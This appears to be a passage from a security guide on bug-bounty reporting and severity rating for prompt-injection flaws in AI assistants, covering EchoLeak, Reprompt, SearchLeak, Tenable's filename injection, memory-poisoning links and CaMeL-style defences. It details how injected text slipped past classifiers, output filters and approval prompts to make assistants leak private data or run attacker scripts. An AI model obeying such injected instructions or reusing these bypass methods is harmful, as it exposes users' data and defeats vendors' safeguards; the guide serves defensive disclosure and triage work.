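To follow Thacker's advice and name the affected feature in a report's title, a hunter must know which feature is at fault. Hunters usually start from a result, such as a login code from somebody's inbox arriving on a server they control, and several parts of the product will have contributed to it. Writing out the attack as a chain of steps makes it easier to find the part the vendor should fix.

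### Writing the attack as a chain

Five questions cover most reports:

1. Where does the attacker's text enter the product?
2. Why does the model obey it?
3. Which permission does the model use?
4. Through which sink do the instructions take effect?
5. Whom does the attack harm, and how?

For each of the first four links, the hunter or triager thinks of a repair and asks whether it would still stop the attack if the attacker reworded the text. The easiest way to answer is to assume that the model follows every instruction it reads. A block on images from unknown servers would then still stop the attack, but a warning in the system prompt would not. The fifth question has no repair of its own, but its answer identifies whose data or money the other repairs have to protect.

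Retesting the reported text and seeing it fail does not prove that the root cause is fixed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 949 injection tests on five models. With no added defence, GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's goal in 36% of them and the newer GPT-5.5 in none. The researchers warn that the zero may only reflect the attacks in their benchmark, and note that in a large test where attackers adapted their texts, some attacks succeeded against every leading model. A vendor that had just switched models could easily mistake a result like GPT-5.5's for a repair of the flaw.

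### Three leaks from one email assistant

Thacker's three examples follow the same chain until the sink. The injected text arrives in a stranger's email, and the model follows it when the user asks for a summary of her inbox. Because the model has permission to read the whole inbox, all her private mail, including any login codes, is within the stranger's reach.

The developer could fix the chain at a point before the sink. The assistant could refuse to read mail from anyone the user doesn't know, which would stop this attack however it was worded. But the user would get no help with a new customer's first enquiry, and an attacker could still write from a friend's hijacked account. The assistant could also process each message separately, so that the stranger's text and the login code were never in the model's context together. The user could then no longer ask which of her invoices she had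 paid, which requires comparing messages. Either change removes much of the reason for having an assistant, so Thacker repairs the sinks.

| How the data leaves | Repair | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The browser loads an image from the attacker's server | Load images only from a few trusted domains, or ask first | Pictures from other sites, or a click to see them |
| The assistant emails the summary to the attacker | Ask the user to approve every outgoing message | A click per message, and replies sent while she is away |
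| The assistant opens a web address that contains the data | Forbid web requests | Any help that needs the web |
| | Ask the user to approve each request | A click per request |
| | Open only addresses the user has supplied | Help with links that the assistant finds for itself |

Fixes that rely on the user's approval are weaker than they look. An approval box for outgoing email protects the user if it shows the recipient and the full text, but she may well agree to one that only asks whether to send the summary. Approval works worse for images and web requests, because she would have to spot a login code in a long web address. Thacker says another fix, opening only web addresses the user has supplied, is becoming more common. It works because the attacker needs the model to write the stolen data into the address, which the model cannot do if the user supplied it.

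Each of the three leaks is a separate vulnerability by the CVE Program's test, since the developer can fix one without touching the others. The fixes even belong in different places, because the user's browser loads the image, while the vendor's own software normally sends the email and makes the web request. Blocking the images stops the image leak wherever the attacker's text came from. If a hunter reproduces that leak with a calendar invitation instead of an email, he has found another way to deliver the text, but the root cause is the one the developer already knows about.

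### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a harder case, because Microsoft already had defences at several links and the attackers got past all of them. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email them. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how his team at the security firm Aim stole data with a single email. The victim only had to use Copilot as usual, without opening the email or clicking on anything.

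The text arrived in an email from outside the company. The email covered many workplace topics so that Copilot would fetch it in answer to many different questions. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions before they reached the model, but the researchers got past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient. The model then followed an instruction to pick out sensitive information, using Copilot's access to an employee's files and messages.

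The sink was automatic image loading, as in Thacker's first example, and Microsoft had two defences against its misuse. Copilot filtered its answers to remove links and images that pointed outside the company, but the filter missed one way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of those domains hosted a Teams service that fetched other addresses on request. That service passed the stolen data to the researchers' server.

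Ravia counts three vulnerabilities in this attack, apparently the injection, the faulty filter and the gap in the list of domains. The rewording test separates them. Retraining the classifier fails the test because the attacker can write another email. Making the filter recognise every form of link passes, as does stopping the Teams service from forwarding requests.

But the last two repairs cover different attacks. In an early version of the attack, Copilot showed the employee a link to click instead of an image. The list of approved image domains doesn't apply to clicked links, so repairing only the Teams service would have left that version working. Repairing the filter would have stopped both versions, but an attacker who found another gap in the filter could still have used the Teams service. The researchers had also found a similar service in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee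 accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

Ravia puts the main fault at the permission link. He calls it an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the company caused the model to use data from inside it without the user's consent. He wants a narrow name because, he says, security researchers could develop a specific defence against stack overflows once they had distinguished them from other buffer overflows. His company sells a defence against scope violations, and he gives no figures for how well it works. If such a product works by recognising suspicious instructions, it fails the rewording test just as Microsoft's classifier did. A rule based only on where the text came from would pass, and would have stopped the Teams, SharePoint and clicked-link versions.

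Microsoft has published much less. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces its record, which assigns one CVE number to the whole chain. Microsoft titled it "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability" and described it in one sentence as "Ai command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information. It classified the weakness as CWE-74, a broad category for injection flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and Microsoft finalised its patch in May. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* adds that Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw on its own side and that customers didn't need to do anything.

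None of these accounts identifies the link that Microsoft repaired, though it may well have been the sink. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists more than a dozen AI products that researchers had shown to be open to this general kind of data theft, and writes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data left. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, recommend repairs at several links at once, including keeping text from different sources apart in the prompt, deciding access by where data came from and tightening the browser's list of domains. That is sensible advice for Microsoft, but it doesn't tell a hunter which link to call the root cause.

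### One repair for all three leaks

Each of Thacker's repairs closes one way out of the email assistant. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), a design that could close all three. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains how the design works and improves on his own 2023 idea.

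CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model can plan the use of tools such as email, but it sees only the user's request. The quarantined model reads the emails and has no tools. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. Before anything opens the email, the privileged model writes a short program with three steps:

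1. Fetch the last email.
2. Have the quarantined model find Bob's address in it.
3. Send the reminder to that address.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs the program. Hidden text in the email cannot add a fourth step, because the model that reads the email can't change the program.

Willison's original idea went about this far, and the DeepMind researchers found a gap in it. Hidden text could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the program would send the message there. CaMeL's interpreter therefore labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Anything the program derives from that data gets the same labels. Bob's address came from an email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. A policy for the email tool could then let the message go to an address the user already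 trusts, and ask her before sending it to any other.

In Thacker's assistant, a request to summarise the inbox would produce a program that fetches the messages, has the quarantined model summarise them and displays the result. The program contains no step that sends email or opens a web address, so two of the leaks fail whatever the stranger wrote. But the program does display the summary, and the quarantined model could put an image in it. The image leak would therefore remain unless the developer treats loading an image as sending data out and writes a policy for it.

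The number of root causes therefore depends on what counts as the same attack. Blocking outside images stops the image leak whatever the injected prompt's wording or source, but an attacker who wants the login code can still get it through an outgoing email. Thacker's examples have three root causes if "the attack" means stealing data through an image, but only one if it means a stranger's email causing the assistant to give away private data. In that case, the root cause is that the assistant lets untrusted text control what it does with private data.

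Repairs between these two levels give different counts of root causes. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses a paper that proposes restricting agents so that they cannot take on arbitrary tasks. For example, an assistant could lose its email and web tools as soon as it reads a message from a stranger. This repair would close two of Thacker's leaks but not the image leak, which would need a separate repair, so the count would be two root causes.

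The CVE Program's test doesn't settle whether the three leaks are one problem or several, because the developer can fix them separately or together. The vendor's planned fix is a more useful guide. A vendor that is rebuilding its assistant along CaMeL's lines can reasonably treat the leaks as one problem. If it plans only to block images, two leaks will remain, and it would be wrong to close all three reports on the grounds that they share a design flaw it doesn't plan to repair.

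### What CaMeL costs

Few vendors will rebuild a product if the result is much less useful. CaMeL requires someone to write and maintain policies for every tool. It can also ask users for approval so often that they stop reading the requests. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge both problems. Willison adds that careful people are fooled too, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

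Most measurements of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks into which testers can insert hidden instructions. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so *Indirect Prompt Injections* repeats the published ones. In the published results, CaMeL with GPT-4o completed 53.6% of the tasks without an attack, and no attack succeeded against it. In their own tests, GPT-4o without a defence completed 83.0%, but attackers succeeded in more than half of the attacked runs.

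*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a lower completion rate for CaMeL, which again stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Two other defences completed 59 each. One was SecureClaw's own system, and CaMeL had to run through an adapter, which may have lowered its score.

CaMeL plans without seeing the data and checks actions against policies, and later studies suggest that the policy checks reduce task completion more than the planning does. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two different models. It completed 67% and 71% of the runs with policy checks off, and 37.5% with either model when the checks were on. These figures are rough because there were few tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any policies on a different benchmark of 112 tasks. Its completion rate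 was 21.6 percentage points lower than that of undefended agents on average across five models, and 13.4 points lower with the two strongest.

Better models may therefore reduce the drawbacks of planning blind. They are less likely to reduce the drawbacks of the policies, because some tasks require the agent to do exactly what a strict policy forbids. If a user asks her assistant to pay the bill in an attached file, the payment details have to come from an untrusted document. Garby and colleagues built a system that lets the planning model approve such uses of data before it sees anything untrusted. With GPT-5.2, the system completed 75% of the banking runs that contained no attacks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs that contained them.

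In both of those runs, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from cannot help here, because the user did ask the agent to act on whatever the file contained. The agent would have to judge whether the request looked suspicious, which is the same problem as with the AI log analyst. The DeepMind researchers encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop.

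CaMeL is also harder to apply when an agent works by looking at a screen, because the agent's next step depends on what appears there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the privileged model write a long plan in advance, with alternative steps for what the agent might see. The strongest models kept up to 57% of their usual performance. An attacker could not add steps to the plan but could influence which planned steps the agent took. For example, if the plan included closing cookie notices, an advertisement made to look like one could get the agent to click it.

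CaMeL's protection can also fail where one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL but no policies, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker. The first two agents safely treated text hidden in the applicant database as data, but the second included it in its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers stopped this by making agents pass instructions and untrusted data separately.

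Garby and colleagues found smaller mistakes in CaMeL's interpreter, including one that caused untrusted data to lose its label when the program inserted it into a longer text. A programmer can fix a mistake like that with an ordinary code change. So even a vendor that adopted CaMeL would probably keep receiving reports, some with a root cause as specific as the flaw in Adobe's Reader.

### The lethal trifecta

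The chain begins with an attack that somebody has already carried out. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quicker check that a developer can apply to a whole design before anyone attacks it. He warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world

An attacker needs all three to steal data this way, so a developer can prevent the theft by removing any one. Thacker's email assistant has all three, and so did Copilot when Aim attacked it. Willison (2025) described that attack, EchoLeak, as another example of the "lethal trifecta".

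The trifecta is a useful check on repairs at the sink. With images blocked, the email assistant can still communicate by sending email and opening web addresses. A developer who looks only at the reported chain may miss this. Checking for the trifecta requires finding all the ways the assistant can send data out. Willison considers these almost limitless, and includes links that the user has to click.

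Users can also create the trifecta themselves by combining tools from different companies through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools. One tool might read the user's email and another might open web pages. Each could be safe from this attack on its own, but together they give the agent all three capabilities. If a hunter traces the resulting leak, each vendor can truthfully say its own tool worked as intended. The root cause is the combination, which the user chose, and Willison warns users that the vendors cannot protect them from it. Sometimes a single tool has all three capabilities, such as GitHub's MCP tool, which could read public messages from an attacker, open private code and publish what it found there.

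A design without the trifecta can still be unsafe. An intruder can stop the AI log analyst from raising an alert even if it has no connection to the outside world, and an agent can lose money by paying the wrong person without leaking any data. The chain still works for these attacks because it identifies whom they harm and doesn't assume that data leaves the system.

### Naming the flaw and the effect

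Once the hunter has written out the chain, he can base the report's title on it. A good title names the feature the vendor should repair and what the attacker gains. Of Thacker's suggestions, "Data Exfiltration via Dynamic Image Rendering" does both. "Unauthorized Web Requests via AI Agent" identifies the feature, but a triager cannot tell from it whether any data left the product. "Assistant opens web addresses containing private email, exposing it to outside servers" would be clearer.

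Microsoft's title for EchoLeak has the opposite problem. "Information Disclosure" names the effect and could describe almost any leak from Copilot. A hunter reporting the flaw in the Teams service could write "Approved image domain forwards requests to any server, exposing company files to outside senders". Microsoft would then know where to look, and the hunter could describe the injected email in the steps to reproduce.

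If the same data could leak in several ways, the title should name the one the hunter has demonstrated, because the vendor can test and close that one soonest. He can describe the wider design flaw in the body of the report and list the other routes he noticed. In the log analyst case, no separate feature is at fault, so the title has to describe the injection itself, for example "Text in login records stops the AI analyst from raising alerts".

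## Deciding whether a security boundary was crossed and how serious it is

Many vendors decide whether an attack crossed a security boundary by asking whether the attacker gained something that belongs to someone else, such as access to another person's data or the use of their permissions. A triager can therefore accept a hunter's whole account of an attack and still close the report if the attack only changed what the assistant did in the hunter's own session and affected nobody else.

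Suppose a hunter gets a shop's chatbot to list ten recent orders. If he placed them himself, he could have read them on his account page. If another customer placed them, the shop has a serious leak, even if the hunter used the same prompt. He can remove any doubt by opening two accounts and using one to get data out of the other.

Thacker and Miessler could both apply this test without giving up their views on prompt injection, because it depends only on what the attacker got. The test also follows older practice. Microsoft's severity table for online services rates cross-site scripting Low if victims must enter the malicious code themselves. This is known as self-XSS, and bounty programmes often refuse it.

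Red Hat rates flaws in the AI models it supplies in much the same way. A flaw is Critical if attackers can easily use it, without the affected user doing anything, to read, change or delete other users' data or to take a privileged action on another user's behalf. It is Important if the user has to do something first. Red Hat classes unexpected behaviour that doesn't affect confidentiality, integrity or availability as a safety issue, not a vulnerability.

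### Microsoft's ratings for AI flaws

Microsoft's security response centre triages reports using the company's Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems. The classification counts prompt injection as a vulnerability only if the injected instructions cause unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact".

Microsoft rates an injection Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. EchoLeak, which needed no click, fits this description. The rating drops to Important if the user has to do something, such as click a link. If the attacker can only influence the model's output, Microsoft calls the result a content-related issue and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles.

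The severity rating affects the reward. For inference manipulation, the category that includes prompt injection, Microsoft's Copilot bounty rules offer up to $8,000 at the highest severity and up to $4,000 at the next.

Microsoft has rated a one-click attack higher than Important. In June 2026 it patched SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Varonis found and Microsoft rated critical. According to SoylentNews, the victim had to click a link to Copilot's search page whose address contained an instruction. Copilot then searched the victim's email and put what it found into the address of an image. A safeguard turned such images into plain text, but only after Copilot had finished its answer, and by then the browser had already requested the image. Microsoft describes the ratings in its table as guidelines and says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit,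 which may explain the higher rating.

The critical rating is closer to how Microsoft rates Windows flaws. In Microsoft's severity classification for Windows, clicking a link in an email is a normal, simple action. The rating falls only when an attack needs "extensive" interaction, such as typing a web address or clicking through a warning. This rule seems better for Copilot too, because people click links in emails all day and an attacker can send the same link to thousands of them.

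### What Microsoft changed after 2023

When Microsoft announced the first version of the AI table in August 2023, it preferred the term "command injection". Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explains that the ability to inject part of a prompt is a vulnerability only if the injected text substantially changes the model's behaviour, for example by making it perform a completely different task. Adding irrelevant information would not count.

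The current definition requires a security impact instead of a change in behaviour. This makes reports easier to judge in one respect, because a triager no longer has to decide how different a task must be to qualify. It also excludes some harms that the first version covered.

| What the attacker can do | August 2023 | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the answers he sees himself | Not in scope | Content-related issue |
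| Change answers that other users see, or decisions that affect them | Higher severity | Content-related issue |
| Steal another user's data or act on her behalf | Depended on how the product used the response | Critical, or Important if she has to do something |
| Extract the system prompt | Depended on how confidential the prompt was | Not in scope |

The second row matters for the AI log analyst because an intruder who hides a threat from it has manipulated a decision that affects the company using it. The 2023 version would therefore have given the flaw a higher severity. Under the current version, the same attack looks like a content-related issue unless the intruder also steals data or uses somebody's privileges.

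Microsoft still rates tampering with a model's training as Critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users or produces content they see. An attacker who poisons a log-analysis model so that it overlooks him has therefore found a Critical vulnerability, while one who gets the same result by putting a prompt injection in a made-up username may not have found a vulnerability at all. A poisoned model stays wrong for everyone until somebody replaces it, while an injection works only when the model reads it. That is a reason to treat them differently, even though the company that misses the intruder is just as badly off in either case.

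Red Hat rates poisoning through malicious fine-tuning as Low. The two companies agree almost word for word on stolen data but rate this attack near opposite ends of their scales. The boundary test works much better for classifying data theft than wrong answers.

Microsoft may yet widen its criteria. On The CyberWire's *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast* (2024), Microsoft's Andrew Paverd said the company was concentrating on security issues for the moment and planned to think more broadly. But Microsoft (2026) said in May that, for now, it was not changing its severity criteria, which it calls its "bug bar".

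### Extracting the system prompt

Microsoft has reversed its position on extracting system prompts. When it opened a bounty for Bing's AI features in October 2023, the outcomes it sought from hunters included revealing Bing's internal workings and prompts, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft announces AI bug bounty program* (2023). Its current table puts prompt extraction out of scope, however confidential the prompt is.

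OWASP's reasoning supports most of this change. According to the IT security firm TecnetOne, OWASP says that exposing a system prompt is not inherently a vulnerability, and that the risk comes from what the prompt contains or protects. For example, a developer might tell a company's assistant never to discuss salaries. If an employee reads that instruction and then gets the assistant to reveal a colleague's salary, the flaw is that the assistant could fetch the salary for the employee. Hiding the instruction would not have helped for long because, as OWASP notes, attackers can work out an assistant's rules by talking to it and watching its answers.

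But information about how an assistant works can help an attacker. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes how Varonis researchers questioned Copilot about itself and used its answers to find a way to steal data. They called the attack CoSnitch, and Microsoft patched it as CVE-2026-24301. Microsoft could fairly argue that it fixed the flaw that allowed the theft, which was the part that hurt users, and that withholding the information would only have slowed the researchers down.

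Putting every system prompt out of scope goes too far, though. A developer might include a database password in one, and anyone who extracted the prompt could then get into the database. Microsoft would presumably want to hear about that. The hunter would do well to report what the password gives access to and mention the prompt only as where they found it.

### The findings that Microsoft declined

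The Copilot dispute that BleepingComputer reported on 6 January 2026 shows how the test works on borderline reports. The researcher, a cybersecurity engineer named John Russell, had published four findings. TecnetOne describes them as direct and indirect prompt injection that exposed the system prompt, the upload of forbidden files in encoded form, and the execution of commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment. (The count of four presumably treats direct and indirect injection separately.)

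Microsoft closed Russell's cases, saying the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click* (2026). Microsoft's main reason was that he had crossed no boundary, but its statement, as Mynavi News relayed it, also mentioned reports that yield only low-privileged information, which would include the system prompt.

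Russell answered that Anthropic's Claude had refused the inputs that Copilot accepted. He concluded that the problem lay in Microsoft's input checks, not in a limitation that all language models share. But the comparison doesn't show that he obtained anything belonging to someone else, so it doesn't answer Microsoft's main reason.

Other researchers quoted by BleepingComputer were divided. One supported Russell, citing a Word document whose hidden prompt made Copilot behave erratically and crash. Others replied that nobody could eliminate this behaviour without making the product less useful. Mynavi News also reports the view that the findings were vulnerabilities caused by poor input validation, but that it was wrong to pick out individual cases and demand a fix for each.

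The Word document differs from Russell's findings because one person can write it and another can open it. The user who opens it loses her session, although the attacker gains nothing. Microsoft said in 2023 that its existing denial-of-service rules covered attacks that make a model respond slowly, and those rules seem to cover a crash too. The Windows classification gives a Low rating to a web page that crashes the browser when opened. A document that crashes Copilot might deserve the same rating, which would make it a real but minor vulnerability.

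Russell's strongest finding is that he could get an encoded file past the upload filter, after which Copilot could decode and analyse it. As reported, the file affected only his own session. But an upload filter may also protect the vendor, whose servers have to process whatever users send. Using a forbidden file to attack one of those servers would harm the vendor, and a triager who thinks only about other users could miss this. Russell did not report such an attack, and Microsoft could reasonably decline the finding until somebody showed that the filter serves a security purpose.

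Russell only ran commands in Copilot's sandbox, an isolated environment meant for running code, but other researchers have shown more serious problems with it. In 2025 the Dutch company Eye Security found a way to run commands there with system-level access. Microsoft patched the flaw, rated it medium and paid no bounty, according to Windows Report's *Security Flaw in Microsoft Copilot Enterprise Let Attackers Run Code, Now Patched* (2025). *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes a malicious document that led to an escape from the sandbox and let an attacker read a victim's data through her Copilot session.

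### Reprompt

Microsoft patched another Copilot flaw on 13 January, a week after BleepingComputer's article appeared. Varonis had found the attack, called Reprompt, and reported it on 31 August 2025. Harper notes in *This Copilot Exploit Bypasses Safeguards, Steals Data, Even After Chat Is Closed* that it affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version, and that neither company had reported any use of it against real victims.

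The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes how Varonis used a genuine Microsoft link to get Copilot to send a user's data to an outside server. A Copilot link can fill in the user's first question through the "q" part of its web address, and Varonis put instructions there. Copilot's safeguard against such leaks checked only the first request, so the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice. The server then replied with further instructions based on the data it had received. These could request, for example, a list of the files the user had opened that day, and the attack could continue after the user had closed the chat.

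Varonis and Russell both got past a Copilot safeguard with a very simple trick, Varonis by asking twice and Russell by encoding a file. Microsoft fixed Varonis's attack, Reprompt, because the safeguard it bypassed protected users' personal data from strangers, while Russell had shown only that he could put a forbidden file into his own chat.

The boundary test gives a sensible result in both cases. Under its own table, Microsoft should have accepted Russell's report if he had used his injection to read another person's files, but he hadn't. HackingPassion, however, presents the two cases together as evidence that Microsoft dismisses researchers and then turns out to be wrong.

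Rating reports by the data at risk did not lead Microsoft to a lasting repair. Five months later, Varonis again put instructions in a Copilot link for SearchLeak, and CoSnitch also used malicious links. A vendor can rate reports this way and still fix one leak at a time.

### When the user agrees

Some attacks succeed only after the user has approved something, and vendors may then argue that the user is responsible. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, published by the security company Tenable as TRA-2025-53, is a good test of this argument. It concerns a programming assistant inside Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor.

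The attacker adds a file to a project before the victim downloads it. The file's name is an instruction for any AI assistant to read the file and do what it says inside. Copilot Chat included file names in its prompt, so the victim only had to open the folder and type something, even "hello". The assistant then read the file, which contained instructions to run a script that sent the contents of another file to an outside website. Tenable said the attack didn't work every time. In the tests, Copilot Chat was using Claude Sonnet 4, made by the same company as the assistant that had refused Russell's inputs. One assistant's refusals are therefore poor evidence that its maker has solved the problem.

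Tenable acknowledged that some of these actions required the user's approval. It argued that a programmer may approve actions quickly without fully understanding them, and that running a setup script is plausible in many projects. It also tried a version without the script, in which the assistant sent data in a web request. This version let an attacker add fewer files to the project, but the victim had to approve more actions.

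Microsoft replied in October 2025 that the behaviour was not a security vulnerability because it matched the intended design of Workspace Trust. This feature asks users whether they trust whoever wrote the files in a folder, and restricts what the program will run if they say no. Tenable reproduced the attack again that month and Microsoft passed the information to its engineers, but Tenable wrote in its advisory that no fix will follow.

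Microsoft has a good argument, because no vendor can make it safe to run a stranger's code. Programmers have always taken a risk when they run code from a project they don't know, and a malicious setup script can steal files even when no AI is involved. A user who has said she trusts the folder and then approved the script has had two chances to stop.

But a user can trust a project's code without expecting a file name to contain instructions that her assistant will follow. Tenable's injected text also included an instruction for Copilot to say that it was configuring the environment, so the attacker supplied the explanation the user would read before deciding whether to approve the command. She may have seen the true command on her screen, but she would have had no reason to think a stranger had chosen it.

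GitHub, which runs a separate bounty for other Copilot products, states the consent argument in its rules: "Copilot proposes; you decide." A report is ineligible if untrusted content influenced a suggestion that the user then approved. It is eligible if the hunter shows that Copilot made or ran the change without the confirmation that the step normally requires. This rule is easy to apply because a hunter can record the screen to show that no confirmation appeared. However, the rule doesn't help a user who confirmed something because the attacker had misled her about it.

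GitHub doesn't appear to have treated missing confirmation as decisive in every case. *GitHub Copilot CLI Vulnerabilities Allow Remote Code Execution and Malware Download*, a summary by sarelta, describes how a hidden instruction could make Copilot's command-line version download and run malware without the user's approval. GitHub validated the finding but called it a known issue that did not present a significant security risk. Under GitHub's current rules, an unauthorised action without the required confirmation is one of the impacts that can make a prompt injection report eligible. This is hard to reconcile with GitHub's response unless GitHub thought that no confirmation was required in that case.

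The Windows classification handles consent better because a warning can move some of the responsibility to the user only if it is truthful. If an attack succeeds despite a warning, Microsoft generally lowers its severity but still counts the vulnerability. It does not consider how good the warning was or how likely users are to click through it. But if an attacker can make the question "Do you want to run this program?" show the wrong file name, Microsoft treats that as an Important vulnerability in its own right.

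A vendor could apply the same distinction to an assistant's approval box. The user becomes responsible for an action if the box first shows her what will happen, in words the attacker cannot change. Tenable's case falls between the two rules, because the request to run the script could be accurate while the message beside it was not. In Reprompt, the user only clicked a genuine link to Copilot, which does not count as agreeing to give away her files.

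Microsoft does accept some reports about the same product. On 11 November 2025, less than six weeks after it declined Tenable's finding, it published CVE-2025-62453, a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code. According to the description reproduced by Rapid7 (2025), poor checking of AI output let an attacker "bypass a security feature locally". Microsoft rated the flaw Important even though an attack required some action by the user, according to STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025). Neither account names the security feature. A hunter who can show that the assistant got around a confirmation or a restriction, rather than persuaded the user to accept it, has a much better chance of success.

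### Steps that work as designed

Vendors also reject reports by arguing that each step in the attack is normal behaviour. Copilot Chat, for example, is supposed to know the names of files in a project and to run scripts when the user approves. A vendor can make this argument about almost any attack on an agent, because agents exist to read things and act on them.

A Microsoft rule for Windows limits this defence. When an attacker can combine a vulnerability with by-design behaviour to achieve something worse, Microsoft gives the vulnerability the higher rating. Suppose a flaw lets an ordinary user edit a settings file, and Windows, by design, runs whatever program is listed in that file. Microsoft would rate the flaw by the attacker's ability to run programs, not just edit a file.

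Reprompt used two normal Copilot features, filling in a question from a link and keeping the user logged in after she closes the chat. The flaw was that the safeguard checked only the first request. Combined with those features, it allowed continuous theft of personal data. Applied to Copilot, the Windows rule would clearly rate the flaw by that theft rather than as a small gap in a filter. Microsoft's AI table leads to the same result because it rates an injection by its final effect.

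The rule helps Tenable less because it applies only if the attack includes a vulnerability. Under the AI table, injected text counts as a vulnerability only when it produces a security impact. Tenable would say it did, because the attacker obtained a file from someone else's computer. Microsoft would say the user caused this by trusting the folder and approving the script. The by-design defence therefore rests on the same argument as the consent defence, and a triager who has rejected one should not count the other as a separate reason for closing the report.

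The rule also gives vendors a reason to keep a record of findings they decline. Someone might later discover a flaw in how Copilot's servers handle a forbidden type of file, and Russell's encoding trick would then provide a way to reach it. A vendor that had discarded the earlier report would have to work out the connection itself. Hunters already save open redirects until they can combine them with something else.

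### A manipulated summary

Some attacks do harm without crossing any boundary in Microsoft's table. Suppose a supplier sends a contract with hidden instructions for the buyer's AI assistant to leave the penalty clause out of its summary. The buyer reads the summary and signs. The supplier has stolen no data and used none of the buyer's permissions. Microsoft (2025) writes that only some forms of manipulated output lead to specific security impacts, and it would apparently treat this case as a content-related issue.

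The Windows classification suggests another answer, because it defines a trust decision as any action a user takes believing that a particular source is presenting some information. The buyer signed because she believed the summary was the assistant's own account of the contract, but the supplier had decided what to leave out. The comparison isn't exact, since the Windows entry deals with fake windows and false addresses and the buyer was looking at a genuine Copilot screen, but the reason for the rule applies equally to her.

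Vendors have a practical reason not to treat every bad summary as a vulnerability. Assistants leave out important clauses even when nobody is attacking them, so a programme that accepted all such reports would never stop receiving them. Attacks that use hidden text are easier to distinguish from ordinary errors, because a triager can remove the text, ask for the summary again several times, and see whether the missing clause returns. A vendor could accept only reports in which text the user cannot see reliably changes an answer she depends on, though it still could not fully fix the flaw.

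Companies already manipulate assistants for commercial gain. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". When a user clicks one, the prompt tells her assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft warns that this could bias advice on health, finance and security without the user knowing. Like Reprompt, these links put instructions in the web address and need one click, but they are meant to win customers rather than obtain data.

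A company that plants something in the memory of a user's assistant without her agreement has arguably crossed a security boundary, because that memory belongs to her. The Windows classification treats a lasting change to a user's data as tampering and can rate it Important. By that standard, a planted memory is a vulnerability even if the assistant never sends any data out, while a single biased summary may not be.

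This reasoning doesn't extend to the log analyst, which stores nothing false when it ignores an intruder. The better argument there is based on what the vendor sold. A vendor that sells a product to raise alerts promises, at least implicitly, that the people it is meant to detect cannot switch the alerts off, and the CVE Program's definition covers violations of implicit policies. The vendor of a general-purpose assistant that summarises contracts makes a weaker promise, particularly if it tells users to check the assistant's work.

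## Writing the scope of a bounty programme for AI products

Hunters read a programme's scope before deciding what to test, so its wording affects which attacks they report. A vendor writing rules for an AI product has three main options for prompt injection. It can exclude injection by name. It can accept an injection only if the hunter shows that it caused a stated harm, as Microsoft does by requiring a security impact. Or it can give AI reports a separate track, with its own criteria and payments. Google and OpenAI have each changed their approach since 2023.

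### What vendors accept and exclude

Most vendors give hunters no guidance on AI flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products, drawn from lists published by the market research firm Gartner. They used bounty platforms, search engines and the contact files that websites publish for security researchers to find each company's policy. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. About 40% offered rewards, and the study found no way to report a flaw to 96 companies, or 36%.

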